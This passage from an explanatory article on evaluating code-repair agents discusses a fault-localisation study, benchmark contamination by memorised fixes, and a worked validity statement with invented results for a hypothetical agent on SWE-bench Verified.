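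*From Finding to Fixing* does better. It studies fault localisation, which means identifying the code responsible for a bug, and tests whether suggested locations help repair agents. Two API-only models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and the open model DeepSeek-v4 Flash each attempted the same tasks in the same scaffold with and without the suggestions. In 18 comparisons, the suggestions changed the resolve rate by between −4.45 and +0.40 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

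Memorisation can still affect a comparison of the same model with and without file suggestions. If the model has memorised which file the developers changed, suggesting that file adds no information, so the suggestions could look less useful than they would be on private code. In 88.6% to 99.4% of runs without suggestions, agents reached a file that the developers had changed, through memory, good searching or both.

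The researchers acknowledge that "prior exposure may still affect the benefit" of localisation. This is a good limitation because it identifies the result that memorisation could change. They also gave GPT-5.6 Luna the exact functions or classes to edit, taken from the developer patches. Its resolve rate rose by 2.8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 3.6 points on 221 bugs from SWE-bench Pro, where the code's licences may have kept it out of the training data. The similar gains are mild evidence that memorisation isn't masking a large benefit from localisation on Verified, but the Pro fixes are much larger, and the researchers don't claim that Pro is free of contamination.

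A claim must also specify which models it covers. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a study of coding agents that repair rule violations, states that its results "apply to the versions named, as of November 2026".

### A worked validity statement

Suppose researchers have built a repair agent called Mender and tested it on SWE-bench Verified. With invented results, their validity statement might read:

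> Mender and two baselines, a minimal agent and a search-based agent, ran on the snapshot `model-x-2026-06-15` between 3 and 14 September 2026. Each had one attempt per task and a limit of 100 actions, with no network access or later version history. Mender resolved 310 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks (62.0%) and the stronger baseline, the search-based agent, resolved 280 (56.0%), a lead of 6.0 points (95% interval 1.7 to 10.3). Memorised fixes may have raised all of these scores. For 360 tasks (72%), the developer patch was still in the project's code at the model's stated training cutoff, so the model had likely seen it. On the other 140 tasks, Mender resolved 77 (55.0%, interval 46.8% to 63.2%) and the stronger baseline resolved 67 (47.9%), a lead of 7.1 points (interval −0.9 to 15.2). The model may have seen some of these fixes too, in older versions of the code. These results support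 the claim that Mender resolves more SWE-bench Verified tasks than the stronger baseline on this snapshot. They do not establish that it would do so on unseen bugs, and 62.0% is not an estimate of its resolve rate on private code.

The intervals for the leads take into account that both methods attempted the same tasks. If Mender alone solves b of n tasks and the baseline alone solves c, the standard error of the lead is

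√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

On the clean subset, b is 22 and c is 12, so the standard error is 4.1 points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the lead.

The data don't support a claim that Mender's advantage "persists after removing contaminated tasks". The lead is slightly larger on the clean subset, but the interval includes zero. With the same pattern of results, the researchers would need about 180 clean tasks instead of 140 for the interval to exclude zero. They would still need post-cutoff tasks to claim that the lead holds on bugs the model has never seen.
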